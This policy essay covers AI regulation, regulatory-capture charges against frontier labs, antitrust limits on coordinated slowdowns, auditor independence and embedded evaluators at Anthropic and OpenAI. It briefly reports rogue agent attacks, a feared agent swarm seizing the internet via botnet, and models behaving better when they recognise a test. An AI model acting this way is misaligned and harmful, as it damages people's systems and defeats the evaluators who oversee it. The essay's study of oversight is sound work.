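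Britain offers better evidence for the critics. At the government's AI safety summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk were about dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and the fourth was about threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues think an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers, as climate summits do. But when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias, so some of the country's best-qualified testers would not be working on one of the main present harms.

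The renamed institute dropped bias but also took on criminal misuse that is happening now, including fraud and sexual images of children, so the change didn't simply trade present harms for future ones. Ministers may also have had political reasons for dropping bias, since the new American administration disliked the subject.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee didn't rule out catastrophe, and its list of immediate problems included cyberattacks and terrorist material.

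When negotiators added duties for the most powerful models to the EU's AI Act, they kept those for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. The duties for powerful models began to apply in August 2025, but the EU has postponed most of the high-risk ones. A European refused a job by a biased program therefore has to wait longer than planned for the Act's protection. Missing technical standards and pressure from industry explain that delay better than fear of extinction does.

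### Rules that help with both

Many rules would reduce both present harms and the risk of catastrophe. An independent tester with access to a model could check whether it helps with hacking and whether it marks down job applicants with foreign names. A public register of incidents could include wrongful arrests as well as break-ins by AI agents. If developers were liable for the damage their systems cause, they would have a reason to prevent both kinds of harm.

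*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms may also make a catastrophe more likely. For example, if AI-generated misinformation makes people distrust their government, the government will find it harder to manage a pandemic, including one started with help from AI.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments mostly show that one worry about AI doesn't replace another. The evidence that one strengthens the other is weak. In the first study, people who read about extinction became slightly more convinced that AI could cause immediate harms, but the third study found no reliable increase. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far in treating the result as support for the view in its title.

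The rules help with both present and catastrophic harms only if legislators write them broadly. A tester who has a month with a model and instructions to check whether it can help make biological weapons won't have time to test how it handles job applications.

### Where they conflict

California's SB 53 is about disasters on a very large scale, and a rule that narrow leaves out other harms. Suppose a bank uses a small model that wrongly refuses mortgages to thousands of black families. The bank would have no duties under SB 53, because the model took too little computation to train for the law to cover it, and a refused mortgage isn't the kind of harm the law is about.

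This does no harm as long as other laws deal with discrimination, and American law already prohibits it in lending. The families lose out if legislators believe they have dealt with AI and move on, or if the only officials able to examine a model spend all their time on catastrophes. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there can be some trade-offs of this kind. For instance, someone worried about bias might want a developer to put effort into cleaning up training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

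Some precautions against catastrophe could make a present harm, such as surveillance, worse. To catch a customer who is trying to make a pathogen, a company may have to monitor millions of private conversations and check people's identities. People worried about surveillance would be alarmed by this, even though it would please those worried about biological weapons. Legislators could limit what data the company keeps and who sees it, but they can't fully satisfy both groups.

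The clearest conflict would come from a federal law that covered only catastrophic risk but also overrode state laws on every other use of AI. People could lose their state's protection against biased hiring software or deepfakes. None of the main bills before Congress would do this, but companies have asked for relief from state laws in the past.

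## Do the rules that follow from the warnings favour the largest companies?

A law to reduce catastrophic AI risk could protect the public well and still drive small AI companies out of business. Many critics think the largest companies want such a law to push out smaller competitors, few of which could pay for licences, audits and a staff of safety experts.

### Why a company might ask for regulation

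The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually get regulation because they want it. A government can do things for companies that they can't legally do for themselves, such as keeping newcomers out. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly between American states and had not let in a new major airline since 1938. Each protected airline gained a lot, while each passenger lost only a little on every ticket and so had little reason to complain to the government.

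A company can gain from a rule that costs it money. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). If the rule costs competitors more, they have to sell less or raise their prices, and the company can take their customers or raise its own prices.

Companies rarely ask for rules on the grounds that the rules would favour them, and they may not need to. In a 1983 article, Bruce Yandle described laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the legal shops were shut. The two groups didn't have to conspire, because the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also helped the bootleggers.

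A law with both kinds of supporter may still be a good one. Its flaws are often in the details, which the commercial side watches more closely. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described how American environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur eastern coal ended up supporting the same pollution rules. New power stations had to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned western coal, which was already cleaner. The eastern producers kept their customers, and the country paid more than it needed to for clean air.

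### A rule that costs $10 million

Suppose a new AI safety law costs every developer, whatever its size, $10 million a year for audits, security and lawyers. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $20 million would spend 50%.

If the small company was making a profit of $2 million, it now loses $8 million a year and closes. Suppose its customers all move to the large company, which keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar as profit. The large company gains $12 million from them and pays $10 million for the law, so it ends up $2 million better off.

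Now suppose legislators exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $5 billion | $20 million |
| Cost without the exemption | $10 million (0.2%) | $10 million (50%) |
| Result without the exemption | $2 million better off | Closes |
| Cost with the exemption | $10 million (0.2%) | Nothing |
| Result with the exemption | $10 million worse off | No change |

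When the law exempts small companies, a large company pays to comply and gets nothing in return. A company that wanted the law in order to hurt small rivals should therefore oppose the exemption.

Even with exemptions, a company whose revenue grows just past $500 million suddenly has to spend 2% of it on compliance, and a large developer may pass its costs on to the startups that build products on its models. Startups dispute that revenue thresholds spare them, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security. A revenue test can also be too generous, because a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell could train a dangerous model and still count as small.

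The choice of threshold matters just as much. Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. On Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed and renting for $2 an hour, a training run of that size would cost about $14 million, so a rule that cost $10 million to comply with would add roughly 70% to the cost. At California's threshold of 10²⁶, the run would cost about $140 million and the same rule would add 7%. The lower threshold may be safer, but without a revenue exemption it would be much harder on small developers.

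Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, gives some idea of the size of such effects. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that, a week after enforcement began in 2018, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU. The market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of these changes had faded by the end of the year, though not among advertising suppliers. So a rule can help large companies whether or not they lobbied for it, but the advantage doesn't always last.

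### From Altman's licence to Sacks's charge

The accusation that large AI companies want rules that favour them spread after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. Critics mostly focused on that request, although Altman also told the senators that new laws shouldn't hold back smaller companies, researchers or open-source models.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI that June, in *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his version, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted a government-protected cartel, safe from startups and open-source competitors. But Andreessen also has a financial interest in the rules, because his firm invests in startups and he would profit from light regulation.

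In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. Hassabis rejected the charge. Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models at the time, and a licensing law could have stopped it from doing so.

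David Sacks made the best-known version of the charge in October 2025, after Anthropic's Jack Clark published an essay about being afraid of AI. Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting startups. Amodei replied that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had endorsed, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

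That is a good answer about startups, but it doesn't address larger competitors such as Meta, which the law does cover and which might lose more from a rule that suits Anthropic's way of working.

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that safety rules for AI are vulnerable to capture. Someone can accept this and still want the rules. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to provide the solution.

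### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

The charge became more serious in September 2026, when Amodei asked for limits on the whole industry's progress. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been helping to build its successors since about that summer, which was making progress much faster. The second was that the attacks by OpenAI's agents had shown what a swarm of badly behaved agents could do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

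Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, but he didn't want training to stop. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought current models could teach them a great deal, so an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk.

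The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

Amodei admitted that some of the coordination in the second step was legally difficult and would need government support. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he wrote that the government wouldn't have to take part in the companies' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

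Amodei wrote in the essay that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". His critics can use this sentence against him. He may have meant only that a careful company shouldn't lose its position to a careless one. But a leading company that cared only about profit would also want an agreement that let it slow down and stay ahead.

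In the second essay, which he published on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess the dangers of the models they release commercially.
- **Testing and auditing.** The law would require tests of the models and audits of the companies.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Access of the kind Anthropic had promised voluntarily would become compulsory.
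- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors faster than people can keep up.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The law would also address the overall pace of progress.

Anthropic began following a version of the speed limit at once, with a wait of 14 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, cited a Reuters report that this was far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wanted in the law. Under that law, rivals would have to wait at least four times as long as Anthropic was making itself wait. Anthropic has a decent reason for the shorter wait, because a company that waits alone loses ground every day. The legal limit would also bind Anthropic, perhaps more tightly than others, because the company with the best models loses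 the most research help while those models go unused.

Two other parts of the essay are hard to explain as capture. Amodei wanted the federal law to be a minimum in most areas, leaving states free to go further. He also said that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits when it fails to take reasonable care. A company trying to protect itself would ask for the opposite on both points. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about both, but his *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) also called Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate".

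But the essay was an outline, and Anthropic's lobbyists had been circulating a weaker bill the month before. The export controls are the part of the plan that most plainly holds back competitors. Mowshowitz lists three chip bills that Amodei supports, and denying chips to Chinese developers would hurt some of Anthropic's competitors as well as Nvidia's sales. Amodei's stated reason for the controls is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

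### How others responded

Altman agreed with Dario Amodei within hours that the industry needed to pace itself. He promised to match Anthropic's offer to evaluators, and Musk replied, "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but thought the companies could start work without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption. A few days later he said OpenAI was collaborating with Anthropic and Google (Gonzalez, 2026, *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*). Altman had also called for an agreement between the US and China.

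Trump rejected the AI slowdown that CEOs had called for days earlier. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord with the same companies. Sacks again suspected regulatory capture and dared the companies to slow down by themselves.

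Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed the accord too, but he and Amodei have disagreed all year about China and open-source AI, as Parekh wrote in December. Their businesses would lead them to disagree anyway, since an open model that anyone can run creates more customers for Nvidia's chips.

Opponents of monopoly disliked the plan for different reasons from Trump's. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, though they proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) until January 2025, had rejected a similar argument in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2022, writing that a promise of unrelated social benefits couldn't excuse an illegal merger. In 2023 she warned that AI could entrench the dominance of the large technology companies.

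According to David Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was about to sell shares to the public. Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, suggests that the large AI companies want a moratorium because it would spare them from having to keep outspending each other. He thinks they may never make money, partly because each generation of models loses more than the last and customers can easily switch to a rival.

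Karpf describes a company protecting its success, and Doctorow describes an industry escaping from failure. Either motive could still lead a company to want a slower race.

The economist Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, thought the standard theory of capture didn't fit. In his view, Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe that the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI. That would explain why they both sound altruistic and compete so fiercely. It also suggests a limit to any cartel, because its members have to trust each other at least a little.

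### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, America's main law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually judge agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, including many agreements to restrict output. As Felstead (2026) explained in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, shortly before the September essay, a joint promise to stop developing and releasing models looks a lot like one of those.

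The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead considered several versions of a scheme by researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which companies pause if a model fails a test for dangerous abilities.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still holds back another's product |
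| The companies promise one another that they will pause | High, because it looks like a plain restriction on output |
| A law orders all of them to stop | Very low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

Felstead points out that a pause works better if the companies make firm commitments, notify each other, check compliance and punish anyone who cheats, but that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an illegal agreement.

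Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society that banned its members from competing on price before a client had chosen an engineer. The society said price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court might treat AI differently, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. But a company that wrongly counts on this could face years of litigation and have to pay three times the damages.

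On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would reduce the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. They based the claim largely on the executives' public replies to Amodei six days earlier. According to the writer Amee Vanderpool, the suit also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described the pressure on companies not to slow down alone.

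The plaintiffs will probably struggle to prove an agreement if the public posts are their main evidence. "Dario is right" doesn't commit Musk to a release date. Companies can also lawfully copy each other if each decides independently, which is why Altman could match Anthropic's offer to evaluators. But public statements can still create legal risk. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a company that printed advertising inserts. Its chief executive had described on a call with investors how Valassis and its only competitor could end a price war. The FTC treated that as an invitation to collude, even though the competitor hadn't accepted.

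The subscribers say they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption, according to Fortune. They would have little hope of stopping the companies from asking, because the Supreme Court held in 1961 that railroads could campaign for laws against their competitors in trucking, even if they wanted to destroy the truckers' business. American antitrust law therefore makes it much riskier for AI companies to agree on a slowdown themselves than to persuade the government to impose one on everyone, including rivals who don't want it.

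Competing companies can usually discuss safety with each other lawfully. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law did not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, as long as the sharing was properly designed. The same reasoning should cover a warning that a particular trick defeats a model's safeguards. Conversations about release dates or the size of the next training run are legally riskier, because companies could use them to avoid competing.

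Companies would like more certainty than this. Felstead warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of antitrust law could deter even useful cooperation. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, when Khan still led the FTC, and have since asked the public what should replace them. New guidelines could specify which safety agreements would receive a full rule-of-reason analysis, but they wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Certainty is no easier to get in Europe, because the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin notes.

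### Safety measure or cartel

If the four leading companies agreed not to release a more capable model for six months, they would use the time to test their systems. They would also save money on training, and their customers couldn't leave for something better because nobody would be selling it. The slower progress that benefits safety researchers would harm customers.

The terms of the agreement are a better guide to which description is right than the executives' sincerity.

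| Feature | Fits a safety measure | Fits a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the pause | A failed test for a dangerous ability | A date or sales target the companies choose |
| What ends it | Published evidence that the danger is under control | The companies' consent |
| Who decides | A public body, or an evaluator the companies can't dismiss | A committee of the companies |
| What it covers | Dangerous training and releases | Prices, customers or harmless improvements |
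| What newcomers face | The same tests as everyone else | A requirement that existing members approve them |
| What outsiders can see | Records of meetings and test results | Very little |

A real agreement would probably have features from both columns. Some test results could help criminals, for instance, so companies may have honest reasons to keep them secret. Who makes the decisions seems to matter most, because a public body could stop an agreement that had become a way for companies to divide the market.

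The American government has supervised such an arrangement before. In August 2020 it used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic with some protection from antitrust law. Federal officials ran the arrangement, and the antitrust authorities could monitor it. Amodei has suggested that officials needn't take part in the AI companies' talks, but leaving them out would weaken the safeguard.

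### Who would gain from a slower pace

Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that critics fear a slowdown would consolidate the power of the leading laboratories just as others are trying to catch up. Whether a slowdown would have this effect depends on the kind of limit imposed.

Suppose the leading company's best model scores 100 on some measure of ability and improves by 15 points a year. A follower's scores 80 and improves by 20, so it will catch up in four years. If a law limits every company to 10 points a year, the gap stays at 20 for as long as the law lasts. But if the law instead bans models that score above 100 until better safeguards exist, the follower catches up in a year.

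A limit on the rate of progress therefore protects the leading company, while a ceiling on capability hurts it. In his second step, Amodei asks for limits on the rate. If Anthropic wants to answer its critics, it could support letting companies below the frontier improve at any speed, provided they pass the same safety tests when they reach it.

The example also helps explain Meta's opposition. If strict safety rules simply favoured rich companies, Meta should want them, because it can easily pay for auditors. Mark Zuckerberg instead opposed a coordinated slowdown. His opposition is evidence against the idea that all of Big Tech wants regulation for protection, but it fits the narrower suspicion that the leading AI companies want to keep followers behind them. Nvidia's opposition is weaker evidence about capture, since a chip supplier can lose from a slowdown whichever AI company gains.

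Investors don't agree on what a slowdown would be worth. Smith (2026), in *Roundup #88*, lists investors among the main groups opposing a slowdown, which would be surprising if it created a profitable cartel. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of Amodei's second essay, according to Parekh. Investors may have expected the proposed law to help Anthropic, or been relieved that the company's own wait was only 14 days. The shares had been on the market for less than two weeks, so one morning's trading is weak evidence for either explanation.

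OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly lobbied for the government to review rivals' models as well as their own. This could be an attempt to raise rivals' costs, though the two companies were already bearing such costs themselves. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company whose product is delayed by a review will want its competitors' products reviewed too, whether it cares about safety, fairness or sales. The request would be more suspicious if the companies wanted tests that only their own kind of model could pass.

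That could happen with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and change them. Once people have copies, the developer can't watch for dangerous requests, block a user or withdraw the model, as a company that keeps its weights private can. A rule that required continuous monitoring would therefore in effect ban open weights at the frontier, even if it never mentioned them and applied equally to everyone.

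Amodei's principles needn't go that far. An evaluator can work inside a company that publishes its weights, and can test the model before release. The speed limit is harder to apply, because after publication anyone could use the model to help build another. To make the wait effective, legislators might have to forbid publication until it was over. A delay of 60 to 90 days is much milder than a ban, but it would mainly burden the open-weight developers who compete with Anthropic and OpenAI.

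Published models are hard to recall, which may be a good reason to treat open-weight models differently from closed ones. Some supporters of open-weight models also have a commercial interest in them, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that Nvidia led a letter supporting open-weight models on scientific grounds.

On the evidence so far, the charge of regulatory capture is weakest when made on behalf of startups, which is how critics most often make it. Altman asked the Senate to spare small companies, and the frontier laws in California and New York largely do. A company trying to crush startups would have endorsed a bill that covered them. The charge is more plausible for large rivals that are behind and for developers of open-weight models. Its strength there depends above all on whether the law limits how dangerous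 a model can be or how fast a competitor can catch up, and nobody has written those terms yet.

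## Can regulators use company knowledge without giving up control?

Legislators writing an AI law will need facts from the companies it covers, and officials who rely on a company for facts can come to rely on it for decisions too. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, explains how a regulator might use a company's knowledge and stay in charge.

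### Responsive regulation

Ayres and Braithwaite thought that a regulator who always punishes makes honest managers resentful and secretive, and that dishonest managers exploit a regulator who only persuades. They proposed that regulators start with persuasion. If the company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up a scale of penalties, from a warning to a fine, a criminal charge, a suspended licence and finally closure, and comes back down when the company improves. Most cases stay at the lowest level because the company knows the regulator could eventually close it. The intermediate penalties matter too, because companies wouldn't believe a threat of closure over something as minor as a late form.

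Suppose a frontier AI company skips a test that its own framework requires. A regulator could first ask for the test within a week, then order an outside test at the company's expense, then fine the company, and finally block the model's release. California has only some of these powers. It can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

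The scheme works best when the regulator gets several chances. If a factory hides a leak this year, an inspector may find it next year, but with a sufficiently dangerous AI model, the regulator might not get a second chance. An AI regulator could reasonably use persuasion for late paperwork but start near the top of the scale when a company ignores a failed safety test.

Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed enforced self-regulation. Each company writes rules for its own business, and the regulator approves them or sends them back. Once the rules are approved, breaking them is against the law. The company's compliance staff check that people follow the rules, and must tell the regulator if managers overrule them.

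California's SB 53 resembles enforced self-regulation, except that no official approves a developer's framework or any later change to it. If one did, Anthropic would have needed permission in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause. Approving a separate rulebook for every company would overwhelm most regulators, but there are only about half a dozen frontier developers.

A regulator who works this closely with companies may start to see things their way. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted public interest groups to have the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations, and the same right to sue companies. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, it could only publish the accusation, because the attorney general alone can sue under that law. With the powers Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, the group could have read the internal test results and sued.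 It would also have held secrets that thieves and rival developers want, so legislators would have to require good security from any group they chose.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Outside auditors could do some of the regulator's checking, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor may get the answer it wants. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

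Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. The economists randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for two years. One group went on choosing and paying its own auditors. For the other, the economists changed the system in several ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
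- They sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant. The true figure, based on repeat measurements, was 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the dirtiest plants cutting most. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and were more honest under the new rules, so the old system's main problem was its incentives rather than a few dishonest auditors.

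The companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 hire their own auditors, as the Gujarat plants did. A law could instead make them pay into a common fund and let a public body choose who audits whom. That body could also send a second team to repeat a random sample of the first team's tests on the same version of the model.

The comparison is imperfect because particulates have a legal limit and a unit of measurement, while an AI audit often ends in a judgement on which honest experts disagree. There may also be too few qualified AI auditors to assign at random. The economists changed several things at once, so they couldn't say how much the central pool achieved by itself. The plants had a reason to clean up, since the regulator received the reports and could punish the worst polluters. Under the accord, by contrast, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own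 board.

### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Embedded evaluators see more than auditors who test a finished model. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for a long time before releasing it, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

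In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, what it called employee-like access. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, they received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

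Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories that the two agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish all its safety information because some would help criminals or competitors, but that evaluators could read it and publish reasoned conclusions.

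METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment that autumn, although it used free tokens (the units in which companies sell AI output), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR can afford to refuse payment, since it reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Accenture was also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. So it has two commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates, which puts it in a worse position than the old Gujarat auditors. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding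 would be better, but that neither existed yet.

OpenAI signed narrower agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to examine whether OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire examines what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work.

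OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

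Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and many safety researchers thought these terms fell far short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups really seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but agreed that it didn't meet Altman's pledge.

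The companies also control how long the access lasts. The writer SE Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce expire after a few months or weeks, so their access ends without OpenAI having to revoke it. If a company ends an evaluator's access, the evaluator can embarrass the company by warning the public, but it can't make the company restore access.

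### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best test so far of what such access can achieve. METR staff wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Between 12 August and 29 October, they put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, conducted about 15 interviews, and studied data on training, staffing and the use of AI.

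They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

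The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal account. In August the company had written in a public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a note that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have imagined a much smaller number.

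The difference mattered because a speed-up of that size could trigger a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published both documents on 5 November. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall progress, not what it had observed in current models. METR's work may have prompted this, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares and had lawyers checking every statement about risk.

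Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, which METR quoted, was that the material could help rival developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A year earlier, METR (2025) had judged Anthropic's redactions to a different report justified on balance. This time, as Brinsa notes, METR recorded the company's reasons without endorsing them, and wrote that readers had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

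Anthropic's reason for withholding evidence is plausible. Evidence on how a laboratory sped up its research could help others do the same, which would make the race more dangerous. But a company hiding bad news could give the same reason, and the public can't tell whether it is sincere. A public regulator with a duty of confidentiality could read the full evidence and publish its own conclusion without revealing the secrets.

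The October terms may not produce much more openness. The assessment began two months before Anthropic announced them, and the company could redact any non-public information. The new terms limit redactions to narrower categories, but these include model design, which could easily bear on how fast the models improve. METR also never used the unreleased models in this assessment. Brinsa says METR didn't ask to, though Anthropic could decline individual requests.

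### Bank supervisors without a banking law

Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. When Amodei made an earlier version of this comparison, Karpf objected that the law requires banks to accept supervisors and backs that requirement with large fines. Without such a requirement and fines, he expected companies to capture their evaluators, as Enron captured Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the company collapsed in 2001.

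Karpf also doubted that evaluators could stay independent when they work beside people who earn far more. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argued that an evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and may avoid annoying Anthropic before then. If Anthropic paid the evaluators equally well, they would depend on it directly.

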